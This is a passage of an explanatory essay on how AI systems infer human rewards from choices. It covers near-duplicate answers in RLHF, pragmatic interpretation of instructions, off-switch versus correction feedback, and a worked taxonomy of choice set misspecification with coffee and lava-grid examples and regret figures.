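Chatbot developers learn a reward from many people's choices between two answers. Each person sees both answers, so no uncounted copies distort the sum in any single choice. If everyone shared the same reward function and chose by the formula, extra copies of an answer would do no harm given enough data.

Duplicate answers can do harm when people disagree. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that, in the idealised case of unlimited data and a separate score for each answer, the standard method ranks answers by how often they beat the other answers in the dataset. Adding copies of one answer therefore changes what all the others are compared against.

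For example, suppose 100 people rank three descriptions of Paris, about romance, art and food. Sixty rank romance first, then art, then food. The other 40 rank art first, with 25 putting romance second and 15 putting food second. A developer then adds a reworded copy of the food description, which everyone ranks right next to the original.

| | Average win rate with one food description | With two |
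|---|---|---|
| Romance | 72.5% | 76.7% |
| Art | 70.0% | 80.0% |

Art now ranks first, although nobody's preferences have changed. Halpern and colleagues expect near-copies to be common because language models tend to produce many rewordings of a few basic answers, and the number of each in the dataset depends as much on the sampling as on what people like.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that the standard method is sensitive to near-copies and demonstrate this with real text. They had a language model write descriptions of Paris and play three types of reader, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. The learned reward ranked romance first, but ranked art first after they added near-copies.

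Procaccia and colleagues' remedy resembles that of Bobu and colleagues. They weight each answer according to how much of the space of possible answers lies closer to it than to any other answer, so near-copies split the weight between them. With these weights, the added copies barely changed the rewards. Halpern and colleagues observe that someone still has to decide which answers count as close. The case study used one question and simulated readers, and Procaccia and colleagues make no claim about how often near-copies cause problems in practice.

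### What the speaker could have said

The robot could infer from the earlier instruction "Do not go into the water" that the speaker wanted it to move, but only because she could have told it to stay put. Jeon and colleagues map an instruction to all the paths that comply with it, each equally likely, and then treat the instruction as the speaker's choice among the things she might have said.

Suppose the robot can comply with the water instruction by standing still or by crossing a bridge. The speaker gives a reward of 1 to one of these and 0 to the other, and the robot doesn't know which. The instruction allows both, so its expected reward is 0.5 whichever she prefers. If she could also have said "Stay there" and β is 1, she would give the water instruction with probability 0.62 if she wants the robot to cross and 0.38 if she wants it to stay. Hearing it therefore raises the robot's belief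 that she wants it to cross from 0.5 to 0.62. If it never occurred to her to say "Stay there", the belief should remain at 0.5.

Linguists call this the rational speech act model, and they often add a cost for the effort of each utterance, which Jeon and colleagues' formula lacks. *PleaSQLarify* (2026) uses a version with this cost to interpret database queries. If the longer instruction has a cost of 0.5, the belief rises to 0.65, because the speaker chose it despite the extra effort.

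A robot can't list everything a person might have said, so researchers now use language models to suggest alternatives. *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression* (2026) does this and asks people to rate how natural the suggestions sound. *On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) found that language models that choose their words by pragmatic reasoning did better when they considered 32 alternatives instead of 10. But even with a long list of plausible sentences, the robot doesn't know which ones the speaker considered.

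In *When Contextual Inference Fails*, Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026) tested language models in a building game with two kinds of speaker. A speaker might ask for three blue blocks and then for "two blocks" beside them. One speaker, Pragmatic Pia, leaves out the colour or the number only when the builder should carry it over from the previous structure. The other, Literal Lisa, sometimes leaves it out even when it has changed, so "two blocks" from her is poor evidence that she wants more blue.

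A correct structure earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 10, and asking a question loses 5. Carrying over the missing detail is always right with Pia but right only 4 times in 12 with Lisa, so a builder who always did this would earn 10 points a turn with Pia and lose about 3 with Lisa. Asking Lisa would earn 5. The three models, all from 2025, reported less confidence when Lisa left something out, but they didn't use this well to decide when to ask. Some asked too often regardless of who was speaking, and others kept guessing.

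### What a punishment compares

Praise and punishment depend on what the person expected. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, asked people to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without walking on certain cells. In the earlier rounds, some people's dogs cut straight across those cells, some took a detour around them, and some took the best route. In the third and final round, every dog took the detour.

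| Dog's earlier behaviour | Average response to the first step of the detour, from −50 to 50 |
|---|---|
| Cut across the forbidden cells | 9.8 |
| Took the detour | −18.3 |
| Took the best route | −10.8 |

A learner that takes these numbers as ratings of the step itself will reach opposite conclusions depending on the dog's record. Jeon and colleagues instead treat praise as choosing the robot's actual path and punishment as choosing the path the person expected. The learner then has to guess what the person expected, and the dog's past behaviour isn't a reliable guide. If people had simply expected the dog to repeat itself, the repeated detour should have received a response near zero, but it received the harshest one, perhaps because people expected the dog to have improved.

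The same problem can occur when a person compares two clips of a robot. She sees both clips, but she may judge each by what she imagines will happen next. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes people who prefer a clip in which nothing good has happened yet, because they expect a good outcome later. In an example from *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024), one of two people watching a robot in a grid world believes that it can go through walls. That person rates a robot in a corner highly because the route from there to the goal seems short.

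Rewording a question can change what people compare. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) uses a driving game in which each move costs a point, a coin is worth 1 and the goal is worth 50. One clip may score more points while another makes better progress towards the goal, so which clip a person prefers depends on whether they judge the points scored or the quality of the driving. Rewording the question moved people towards the standard that the learner assumed, though the effect was significant only for some standards and settings. Training people in that standard worked better, but the effect disappeared when they had to apply it in a new game.

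Wording may also affect how people judge text. In a survey of 15 people for *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), average harm ratings for two prompts with the same meaning differed by 17.7 points out of 100, averaged over only two such pairs. The difference was statistically significant for just one pair. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) suggests that asking raters only which answer is better, and not which is worse, may make the learned reward less sensitive to bad answers.

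### Choosing how to object

The usual way of combining feedback treats each press of the off switch and each push of the arm as a separate choice within its own set, although the person could often have done either. Jeon and colleagues argue that the decision to use the switch is informative in itself. They call it a meta-choice and model it in two stages. The person first picks a type of feedback, with its choice set $\mathcal{C}_i$, and then picks an option $c^*$ from that set:

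$$P(\mathcal{C}_i \mid r) = \frac{\exp(\beta_0\, \bar r_i)}{\sum_j \exp(\beta_0\, \bar r_j)}, \qquad P(c^* \mid r) = P(\mathcal{C}_i \mid r)\; P(c^* \mid r, \mathcal{C}_i)$$

Here $\bar r_i$ is her expected reward from using type $i$, given how well she chooses within it, and $\beta_0$ is a new rationality parameter for the choice of type.

Having two stages also prevents a large-scale version of the duplicates problem. If a single list contains a thousand possible corrections, using the off switch, and doing nothing, and all are equally good, the last two have a combined probability of about 1/500, compared with 1/2 in the two-stage model.

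In the paper's experiment, a simulated robot crosses a grid towards a goal, and the person can either correct its path or switch it off. In one layout, every correction leads through lava, so her best choice is to switch it off. A learner that accounts for the meta-choice becomes more certain that lava is bad. In the other layout, a correction is the better choice, and the learner also infers that reaching the goal matters to her because she didn't switch the robot off. When tested in new environments, this learner had lower regret than one that ignored the meta-choice, and its advantage grew with $\beta_0$.

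The extra certainty comes from treating the corrections she didn't make as evidence. Suppose going through lava to the goal is worth either −2 or 1 to her, with equal probability, and stopping is worth 0. The robot is heading for the lava, every correction also leads through it, and both β and $\beta_0$ are 1. If she switches the robot off, a learner that considers only the switch gives −2 a probability of 0.77, while one that also considers the corrections gives it 0.87. If she didn't know she could correct the robot, the right probability is 0.77, so the second learner is overconfident.

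Jeon and colleagues tested what happens when the learner is wrong about $\beta_0$. They simulated people with several true values, had the learner assume values from 0 to 10, and averaged the results over 50 random reward functions. When the person picked the type at random, a learner that assumed she had weighed the types had badly distorted beliefs and high regret. When her true value was 2.5, 5 or 7.5, the learner's beliefs were close to those it would have had with the right value. Using the exact value didn't always give the lowest regret. Jeon and colleagues recommend dropping the meta-choice assumption if the person seems poor at choosing between types.

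That test may understate the danger with someone who knows only about the off switch. The simulated person picked feedback types at random, so the learner sometimes inferred too much from a press of the switch and sometimes from a correction. Someone who knows only about the switch presses it every time, so the learner keeps making the same mistake.

### Wrong set or wrong grounding

Some of these errors are about which options the person considered, and others are about what her choice stands for.

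| Case | What is wrong | What the learner needs to find out |
|---|---|---|
| The person presses the off switch without knowing that she can correct the robot | The set | Which types of feedback she considered |
| Lisa leaves out a colour | The set | Whether she considered naming it |
| A dog's trainer punishes a detour | The grounding | What the trainer expected |
| A viewer judges a clip by how she imagines it will end | The grounding | What she imagines |
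| The learner lists three near-copies of one path | The grouping | Which paths she regards as the same |

Telling the person about the missing option can reveal a wrong set, as with the walker and the nearer shop, but it doesn't help with a wrong grounding. The dog's trainer already knows that praise is also available, so pointing it out to him would achieve nothing.

For punishment, whether the learner's error is in the set or in the grounding depends partly on how we describe the choice. We can say that the trainer chose between praise and punishment, and that the learner was wrong about what punishment stands for. Or we can say that the trainer chose between the dog's path and the path he expected, and that the learner had the wrong second path in the set. Both descriptions give the same formula and the same inferred reward.

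Merging three identical paths into one option also gives the same prediction as keeping all three at a third of the weight each. The two methods can give different predictions when the paths are only near-copies. Merging the three right-hand routes in the grid study, for example, would discard the fact that people liked one of them better than the other two.

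## Five classes of choice set error

Even if the learner and the person divide up the options the same way, the learner can include options the person didn't have or leave out options she did. Freedman and colleagues sort these errors into five classes. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* has become the usual reference for the problem, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites it for the finding that some types of error badly hurt performance while others don't hurt it at all.

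### Two questions about the sets

The classes depend on how the assumed set $C_R$ overlaps with the true set $C_H$, and on where the best option is. The best option is the one with the highest true reward in either set.

| | $C_R$ lies inside $C_H$ | $C_R$ contains $C_H$ | The sets partly overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best option is in both sets | A1 | A2 | A3 |
| The best option is only in $C_R$ | Impossible | B2 | B3 |

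The empty cell would be B1. If the learner assumes only options the person really had, the best option can't be in $C_R$ alone.

The table could have had a third row, for cases where the best option is in $C_H$ but not in $C_R$. Freedman and colleagues leave it out because they expect the person to choose the best option, and the learner would detect any choice outside $C_R$ and return to its safe default.

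The simulated person who considers only paths ending at the goal is an example of B2, because the learner assumes she considered all of those paths and others too, and the best path ends somewhere else. Larian and colleagues treat each step of a demonstration as a choice among all the actions the environment allows. If a person had fewer actions in mind, the error is A2 or B2, depending on whether they included the best one.

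*Introduction to choice set misspecification in reward*, a forum post explaining the taxonomy, defines $C_R$ correctly but then confuses it with the robot's own abilities. Its example of an "impossible" choice is a person jumping onto a table to clean a high rack, which the robot can't do. But the jump is outside $C_R$ only if the robot assumes the person can't do it.

### One cup of coffee, five ways to misread it

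With some changes, Jonnavittula and Losey's coffee example can illustrate all five classes. A user steers a robot arm that is carrying a cup of coffee. The learner assigns equal probability to two hypotheses, "upright" (she wants the cup kept upright) and "spill" (she wants the coffee spilled). If she spills a fraction $s$ of the coffee, the reward is $-s$ under "upright" and $+s$ under "spill". β is 5. The user actually wants the cup upright, and she always chooses the best option available to her.

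The Boltzmann formula gives each option a weight, $e^{-5s}$ under "upright" and $e^{5s}$ under "spill":

| Fraction spilled | Weight under "upright" | Weight under "spill" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| ¼ | 0.2865 | 3.49 |
| ½ | 0.0821 | 12.18 |
| ¾ | 0.0235 | 42.52 |
| 1 | 0.0067 | 148.41 |
| Sum of all five | 1.3988 | 207.6 |

Take the B2 case first. The user is clumsy with the joystick and can only spill three quarters of the coffee or all of it, so she spills three quarters. The learner assumes that all five options were open to her. It therefore calculates

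$$P(\tfrac34 \mid \text{upright}) = \frac{0.0235}{1.3988} = 0.017, \qquad P(\tfrac34 \mid \text{spill}) = \frac{42.52}{207.6} = 0.205$$

and its belief in "upright" is $0.017/(0.017+0.205)$, or 0.08. With the correct set, the sums would cover only the last two options. The probabilities would be $0.0235/0.0302 = 0.78$ and $42.52/190.93 = 0.22$, and the belief in "upright" would be 0.78.

The same calculation for the other classes gives:

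| Class | Fractions she could spill | Fractions the learner assumes | She spills | Correct belief in "upright" | Learner's belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0, ¼, ½, ¾, 1 | 0, ¼ | 0 | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| A2 | 0, ¼ | 0, ¼, ½, ¾, 1 | 0 | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| A3 | 0, ¼, ½ | 0, ½, 1 | 0 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| B2 | ¾, 1 | 0, ¼, ½, ¾, 1 | ¾ | 0.78 | 0.08 |
| B3 | ¾, 1 | 0, ¼, ½, ¾ | ¾ | 0.78 | 0.02 |

In the A1 row, the learner might believe that the cup has a lid that lets out at most a quarter of the coffee, so it gives her too little credit for spilling none. In the A2 row, the cup has such a lid but the learner doesn't know. It thinks she could have emptied the cup and chose not to, so it becomes too confident in a conclusion that happens to be true. In the B3 row, the learner assumes she had three options that she didn't have, and leaves out the only worse option she did have.

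There is a shortcut that shows why the numbers come out this way. The options in each of these sets are evenly spaced, and for such sets the odds depend only on how much she spilled and on the midpoint $m$ of the assumed set:

$$\frac{P(\text{upright} \mid s)}{P(\text{spill} \mid s)} = e^{2\beta(m - s)}$$

The learner leans towards "upright" if the user spilled less than the midpoint of the choice set it assumes, and towards "spill" if she spilled more. The clumsy user's true set has a midpoint of ⅞, so a learner using that set would treat a spill of ¾ as evidence for "upright". In B2 the learner's set has a midpoint of ½, so it treats the same spill as evidence for "spill". β affects how strongly the learner leans but not which way, so, as Jonnavittula and Losey say, the learner gets the coffee example wrong for any β above zero.

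### Where her choice ranks

Freedman and colleagues rank the options in $C_R$ by true reward and explain the difference between the classes by where the person's choice falls in that ranking.

In the A classes, she picks the best option across both sets, so her choice is also the best in $C_R$. In B2, the learner's set contains all of her options. If at least two of them had different rewards, one was worse than her choice and is also in $C_R$, so her choice can't come last. In B3, the learner may have left out every option worse than her choice, so her choice can come last.

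To see why the rank matters, compare the true reward $r$ with its exact opposite, $-r$, and suppose that $C_R$ has $n$ options. Under the Boltzmann formula, the best option is at least as probable as any other, so its probability is at least $1/n$. The worst option's probability is at most $1/n$. An option that is best under $r$ is worst under $-r$. So if her choice is the best in $C_R$, it can never make the learner favour the opposite of the truth over the truth, and if it is the worst, it can never make the learner favour the truth over its opposite. (Some third hypothesis may still do better than either.)

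The argument is inconclusive for choices in the middle, and B2 is more dangerous there than the ranking suggests. The clumsy user's spill ranks fourth out of five options, and the learner counts the three better ones as things she turned down. This lowers its belief in "upright" to 0.08, not much better than the 0.02 in B3.

When the reward has more than one feature, a learner with a B2 error can still infer part of it correctly. In an example from Freedman and colleagues, a person wants a robot to avoid lava and finish quickly, but both of the paths she can show are long and cross lava. She picks the one with slightly less lava. In the B2 version, the learner's set includes shorter paths that cross the same amount of lava. The learner correctly infers that she dislikes lava, but also infers that she likes long paths. In the B3 version, her path is both the longest in the learner's set and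 the one with the most lava, so the learner concludes that she likes both long paths and lava.

B2 and B3 also differ in how well the wrong answer fits the spill. If the learner assumed perfect choice, neither hypothesis in B2 could explain a spill of ¾, since someone who wanted the cup upright would have spilled nothing and someone who wanted the coffee spilled would have emptied the cup. The learner could take this as a sign that its model was wrong. In B3, ¾ is the largest spill the learner assumes was possible, so "spill" fits perfectly and there is no such sign. A learner with many hypotheses might get no warning in B2 either, because one of them might be that she wants exactly three quarters of the coffee gone.

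Freedman and colleagues mention in passing that the ranking argument requires the person to have had more than one option. The paper's opening example is a single-option case, although the forum post calls such cases special and impractical. The shopper who notices only the flashy peanuts has one option. If she would have preferred the plain pack, the error is B2, and her choice is the worst in the learner's set. The man who has never heard of the nearer doughnut shop is in the same position.

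The argument also assumes that she picks her best option, but people make mistakes. The A1 user can do anything from keeping the cup level to emptying it. If she chooses according to the formula with a β of 5, she spills a quarter of the coffee on about one attempt in five. After seeing this, a learner with the correct set would still give "upright" a probability of 0.92. The learner that assumes there is a lid treats a quarter as the most she could have spilled, so the probability it gives "upright" falls to 0.22. A single mistake can therefore reverse the conclusion even in an A class, although her better attempts will outweigh it in the long run.

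### The learner can't tell which class it is in

Placing an error in the table requires knowing the true choice set and which option is truly best. The learner has neither piece of information, and which option is best depends on the reward it is inferring.

Suppose the learner assumes that a user could spill 0, ¼, ½ or ¾, and she spills ¾. It gives "spill" a probability of 0.98. If she wanted the cup upright and could only have spilled ¾ or everything, this is the B3 error from the table. But if she wanted the coffee gone and could have spilled ½ or ¾, it is A2, and the learner is right. The behaviour, the assumed set and the resulting belief are identical in both cases. The taxonomy is therefore more useful to a researcher running simulations, or to a designer asking which errors a rule for building $C_R$ tends to produce, than to a learner in the middle of a task. (Whether such a rule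 should lean towards large sets or small ones is a separate argument.)

The classes also ignore how far apart the sets are. These cases all use the same two hypotheses and the same β:

| Class | Fractions she could spill | Fractions the learner assumes | Correct belief in "upright" | Learner's belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B2 | ¾, 1 | ½, ¾, 1 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| B2 | ¾, 1 | 0, ¼, ½, ¾, 1 | 0.78 | 0.08 |
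| B3 | ¼, ½, ¾, 1 | 0, ¼, ½, ¾ | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| B3 | ¾, 1 | ½, ¾ | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| B3 | ¾, 1 | 0, ¼, ½, ¾ | 0.78 | 0.02 |

B3 contains the worst possible case, but you can't tell how bad an error is just because it is B3. A B3 error can leave the learner with the right conclusion, and a B2 error can be worse than a B3 error.

Economists who study the same problem tend to ask about size and direction instead. Li, Adamowicz and Swait (2015), in *The effect of choice set misspecification on welfare measures*, use simulations to measure how far, and in which direction, the error shifts estimates of what people gain from an option. Direction matters because two sets can agree on one feature and differ on another. Ton, Duives and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating a data-driven approach for choice set identification*, compared the routes that cyclists took through central Amsterdam with routes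 from an algorithm that searches for short paths. The average lengths were almost identical, at 1.93 and 1.92 kilometres, but separate cycle paths made up 38 percent of the cyclists' routes on average and only 8 percent of the algorithm's. A learner that used the algorithm's routes as $C_R$ might overestimate how much cyclists prefer cycle paths, if the cyclists had never considered many of the routes without such paths.

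### Choices the learner thought impossible

Freedman and colleagues treat a choice outside $C_R$ as an easy case, but such choices are very common in transport research. Ton and colleagues call this a false negative, meaning that the assumed set lacks the route the traveller took. (A false positive is a route in the set that the traveller never considered.) In the earlier studies they collected, route-generating algorithms missed between 26 and 80 percent of observed routes. At those rates, a robot that reverted to a safe default whenever a choice fell outside $C_R$ would be of little use.

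The third row the taxonomy leaves out is also harder than it looks. If the A1 user has all five options and the learner assumes she has all of them except keeping the cup level, the best option is outside $C_R$. With a β of 5, she keeps the cup level on 71 percent of attempts, and the learner detects the error. On the other 29 percent she spills some coffee, and the learner updates as if its assumed choice set were correct.

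Other methods can still run when the person's choice is missing from the assumed set. Jonnavittula and Losey call it trivial to add the observed choice to that set. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) compares what the person did with slightly altered versions of it, so her choice is always included. *A Connection between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (2016) describes guided cost learning, which estimates the denominator from sampled paths and weights these partly using an estimate of how the demonstrations are distributed.

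Adding the choice works well when the learner has underestimated what the person can do. Suppose it assumes that a user can only spill ¾ or 1, but she can also spill ¼ or ½, and she spills ¼. If the learner adds ¼ to its set, its belief in "upright" becomes 0.98, the same as with the correct set, whereas stopping would have discarded good evidence.

Adding the observed choice to the set works badly if the learner had overrated the user. Suppose it assumes that she will spill nothing or ¼, but she is clumsy and spills ¾. The set becomes 0, ¼ and ¾, and she has chosen the worst option in it. The learner's belief in "upright" falls to 0.02, when it should be 0.78. The addition has replaced a visible error, which gave the learner a reason to be careful, with a B3 error that gives no warning.

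Economists often leave options out of the denominator on purpose, because they can't compute it over every option. *A Bayesian perspective on sampling of alternatives* (Dekker and Bansal, 2021) describes the usual solution, which is to use a sample of the options that always includes the chosen one. The smaller denominator makes the choice look more probable than it was. In 1978 Daniel McFadden showed how to correct for this by adding a term to the utility of each option in the sample. The term is the logarithm of the probability that the researcher would have drawn the same sample if the person had chosen that option. If this probability is the same for every option in the sample, the terms cancel and no correction is needed.

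Adding a surprising choice to a fixed list breaks that condition. The learner used the set 0, ¼ and ¾ only because the user spilled ¾. If she had spilled nothing, it would have used 0 and ¼. The set therefore reveals her choice. If we apply Bayes' rule as McFadden's correction does, the probability that she chose ¾ given this set is 1 under both hypotheses, so the learner's belief should stay at 0.5. The drop to 0.02 comes from how the learner built the set. The correction can't produce the right answer of 0.78, because it works only when the researcher knows the full set of options and has sampled from it.

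The learner could also discard the choices it didn't expect. If $C_R$ lies inside $C_H$ and the person follows the Boltzmann formula, the learner will still infer the right reward, though more slowly than if it could use every choice. For example, the A1 user spills half the coffee or more on about 8 percent of attempts. On the rest, she keeps the cup level 78 percent of the time and spills a quarter 22 percent of the time. A learner that assumes only those two options would expect the same rates from someone who wants the cup upright. This reasoning depends on the independence of irrelevant alternatives, and may fail if the person's choices violate it.

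Recording an unexpected choice as something else is much riskier. *The Choice Set Matters* (Campbell, 2026) simulates shoppers using a well-known dataset on breakfast cereal. In the simulation, richer shoppers care less about price, and shops in richer areas also sell premium versions of each cereal. A researcher who doesn't know about the premium versions records anyone who buys one as buying no cereal. Richer areas then seem to buy less cereal, and the model can fit this only if richer people care more about price. The estimated effect of income changes from +13.96 to −2.36. With the premium cereals included, the same method recovers the true value.

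## What the experiments found, and when the error averages out

The coffee example has only two hypotheses and five options. Freedman and colleagues simulated a robot crossing grids of lava to see how much the classes matter when there are more paths and more possible rewards. They also proved that the error does no harm on average under certain conditions, but those conditions exclude the most harmful classes.

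### Lava, a goal and 35 steps

The main experiments use four grids, each 20 squares by 20. Every square has a lava value between 0 and 1, and the bottom-right square is the goal. The robot starts in the top-left corner and moves one square at a time, in any of eight directions, until it reaches the goal or has taken 35 steps. The shortest route takes 19 diagonal steps.

The reward is a weighted sum of the lava the robot touches, whether it reaches the goal, and how many steps it takes. The learner is given the goal's weight, which is 2, but not the weights on lava and steps. Either of these can be positive or negative, so the learner doesn't initially rule out that the person likes lava or long routes.

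To build the choice sets, Freedman and colleagues listed every path that would be best under at least one of the candidate rewards. They drew random pairs of sets from this list, one true and one assumed by the learner, that fitted the class they were testing. They threw out duplicates and any pair in which the person's choice fell outside the learner's set. They tested each class on six pairs in each of four worlds, for 24 runs per class.

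In each run, the simulated person demonstrates the best path in her true set. The learner interprets this one demonstration twice, once with the true set and once with the assumed set. Each time, the robot averages the weights it now considers possible and plans the best path for that average. Regret is the difference between the two paths, scored by the person's real reward:

$$\text{regret} = r(\xi_H) - r(\xi_R)$$

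Here $\xi_H$ is the robot's path when the learner used the true set, and $\xi_R$ is its path when the learner used the assumed one. Regret therefore compares the robot's path with the one it would take if the learner had the right options, not with the best possible path. Even with the right options, a learner that has seen one demonstration is still unsure what the person wants and may plan badly. If the wrong set happens to lead to a better plan, regret is negative.

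### Regret in the five classes

The median regret was 0 in every class. In a typical run, the wrong set changed the learner's beliefs but not enough to make the robot do worse. The means differ much more:

| Class | Mean regret | Standard deviation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.04 | 0.49 | not reported | not reported |
| A2 | −0.04 | 0.49 | not reported | not reported |
| A3 | −0.001 | 0.60 | −1.11 | 1.17 |
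| B2 | 0.228 | 0.64 | −1.00 | 1.64 |
| B3 | 2.059 | 6.38 | −1.00 | 24.73 |

Reaching the goal is worth 2, and the worst B3 run lost more than twelve times that. That run accounts for half of the B3 mean, which would be about 1.07 without it. At least one other run must have had a regret above 9, because the standard deviation could not otherwise be as high as 6.38.

With 24 runs per class, these means are imprecise. The 95 percent intervals are roughly −0.03 to 0.49 for B2 and −0.5 to 4.7 for B3, and they are crude because the data are so skewed. Both include zero, so the averages alone are weak evidence that either class does harm. There is better reason to worry about B3 because the ranking argument shows why a person's choice can be the worst option in the learner's set, and because regrets this large did occur.

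The evidence that A2 helps is weaker still. Freedman and colleagues write that regret tends to be negative for A2, but the mean is only −0.04 and the standard deviation is 0.49, so A2 must also have done harm in some runs. The published quartiles don't settle the question, because they contain a misprint that puts A1's lower quartile at 0.17 and its upper quartile at 0. A1 did harm in at least a quarter of its runs if the two columns are swapped, but helped in at least a quarter if a minus sign is missing.

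The A1 and A2 figures are also mirror images to the last decimal. Independent random draws would almost never produce that, so the A2 runs are almost certainly the A1 runs with the true and assumed sets swapped. If so, the two classes together provide 24 independent results rather than 48.

### How a robot comes to want lava

The person in the paper's lava example dislikes both lava and long paths, but in the B3 version the learner concludes that she wants both. Made-up numbers show how strongly it comes to believe this and what the belief costs her. Suppose that every path reaches the goal and that these are the options:

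| Path | Steps | Lava | In her true set | In the learner's B2 set | In the learner's B3 set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one she shows | 30 | 10 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Her only alternative | 30 | 11 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Shorter, same lava | 26 | 10 | No | Yes | No |
| Shorter, less lava | 26 | 8 | No | No | Yes |
| Slightly shorter, much less lava | 29 | 6 | No | No | Yes |

Let the weight on each unit of lava be either −0.7 or +0.7, and the same for each step. That gives four hypotheses, which the learner considers equally likely at first. With a β of 1, its beliefs after the demonstration are:

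| What she wants | With her true set | With the B2 set | With the B3 set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little lava and a short path (the truth) | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Little lava and a long path | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| Much lava and a short path | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Much lava and a long path | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.76 |

With the true set, the learner infers something about lava but nothing about length, since both of her paths take 30 steps. With the B2 set, it is right about lava but wrong about length. With the B3 set, it is wrong about both, because that set lacks the one path that made her choice look sensible.

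The robot acts on its average weights, which in the B3 case are about +0.57 for each unit of lava and +0.48 for each step. It will use all 35 steps, stay in lava as much as it can, and move onto the goal at the end. If it can spend every step in full lava, the person loses 35 × 1.4, or 49. With the true choice set, the robot would have avoided lava and given no weight to path length. If there is a lava-free route to the goal, she would then have lost at most 24.5, so the regret is at least 24.5. A single misread demonstration can therefore produce a loss comparable to that of the worst run in the study.

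### A person who always stops at the goal

Random sets show what can go wrong but don't explain why a real person's options would differ from the learner's, so Freedman and colleagues added a fifth grid where the difference has a more natural cause. To many people, "goal" suggests the end of the journey, so the simulated person considers only paths that finish there. The learner treats the goal as one feature among several and assumes that she considered every path that would be best under some reward.

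The two sets differ by a single path, which avoids the lava but never reaches the goal. Because the person doesn't think of this path, she demonstrates a long route through lava. The learner assumes she rejected the lava-free path, which counts against the true explanation that she dislikes lava. The regret was 0.666, a third of what the goal is worth.

The error is B2 rather than A2 only if the lava-free path is the best one. That path gives up the 2 points for the goal and runs for the full 35 steps, so it is best only if the lava on her own route is worse for her than that. The paper describes her as "forced" to show the lava route because the other path doesn't occur to her. This implies that she would have preferred the other path, so the error is B2. The regret is about three times the B2 average but well below the B2 maximum.

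This example covers one person in one world, and the researchers suggested the bias but did not measure it in people. It still shows that a single extra path in the learner's choice set can be enough to do harm.

### The theorem of zero expected regret

The mirror-image results for A1 and A2 led Freedman and colleagues to a theorem about a learner that observes many people with many choice sets. The theorem has two main premises.

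The first is that, for every pair of choice sets, mistaking one for the other is exactly as common as the reverse. In the coffee example, the A2 error must be as common as the A1 error, which swaps the same two sets.

The second premise is that the person would make the same choice from either set. This holds in the coffee example for a user who wants the cup upright, because both sets include the option of spilling nothing and she would always choose it.

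If both premises hold, the expected regret is zero. To prove this, let $V(C, c)$ be the true reward the robot earns after the learner assumes the set $C$ and sees the choice $c$. Then

$$\text{Regret}(C_H, C_R) = V(C_H, c) - V(C_R, c)$$

Now swap the two sets, so that the person has $C_R$ and the learner assumes $C_H$. She still chooses $c$, so

$$\text{Regret}(C_R, C_H) = V(C_R, c) - V(C_H, c) = -\,\text{Regret}(C_H, C_R)$$

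The two situations are equally likely, so every loss has a gain of the same size to cancel it.

The proof doesn't use the Boltzmann formula. It would still hold if $V$ came from any other fixed rule for turning a set and a choice into behaviour, even a terrible one. So zero expected regret means only that the learner does as well on average as it would with the right sets, and it may still do badly.

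Freedman and colleagues apply the theorem to A1 and A2, which turn into each other when the sets are swapped. It also applies to A3, because swapping the sets in an A3 pair gives another A3 pair. The observed A3 mean of −0.001 is consistent with this, though with so few runs any mean between about −0.2 and 0.2 would have been unsurprising.

### How a false belief can help

Losses and gains can cancel only if some mistakes make the robot behave better. Suppose that after watching the coffee user once, the robot can either act on its best guess about what she wants or ask her. A wrong guess reduces her reward by 1, while asking reduces it by 0.1 and tells the robot what she wants. The robot should ask unless it is more than 90 percent sure of its guess.

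In the A2 coffee case, the user can spill at most a quarter of the coffee and spills none. With the true choice set, the learner assigns a 78 percent probability to her wanting the cup upright, so the robot asks her, which lowers the reward by 0.1. With the assumed set, the probability is 99 percent and the robot goes ahead without asking, so the regret is −0.1.

She never had the chance to refuse the larger spills, but she would have, so the imaginary refusals correctly indicate her preferences. In the A1 case, where the two sets are swapped, the robot asks unnecessarily, and the regret is +0.1.

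Extra options can help a learner that assumes the person chooses perfectly, because each one adds an inequality that the reward must satisfy. If her choice really is the best in the larger set, the true reward satisfies all the inequalities, so the extra ones can rule out only false hypotheses.

A learner that expects noisy choices has no such guarantee, so extra options can do harm even in A2. Suppose the learner imagines an option the person never had, which is worse than her choice by 0.1 under the true reward and by 5 under a false hypothesis. The learner thinks she rejected this option, which is more likely under the false hypothesis. If her real set had one other option, which both hypotheses rate 1 below her choice, adding the imaginary option lowers the learner's belief in the truth from 0.50 to 0.38 (with β = 1).

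### Errors with nothing to cancel them

The second premise fails in the B classes. The best option is in the learner's set but not in the person's, so she would choose differently if she had the learner's set. If the two sets are swapped, she chooses the best option, and the learner observes a choice that is not in its own set. Freedman and colleagues leave such cases out of the taxonomy, so B2 and B3 have no swapped counterparts in it.

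The coffee example shows how this affects the average. In the first two rows below, the user wants the cup upright. The last two rows have the same pairs of choice sets, but the user wants the coffee spilled, perhaps because it is stale. When the learner sees a choice it thought impossible, the robot asks the user.

| She wants it | She could spill | The learner assumes | She spills | Cost with the true set | Cost with the assumed set | Regret |
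|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upright | 0, ¼ | 0, ¼, ½, ¾, 1 | 0 | 0.1 (asks) | 0 (guesses right) | −0.1 |
| Upright | 0, ¼, ½, ¾, 1 | 0, ¼ | 0 | 0 (guesses right) | 0.1 (asks) | 0.1 |
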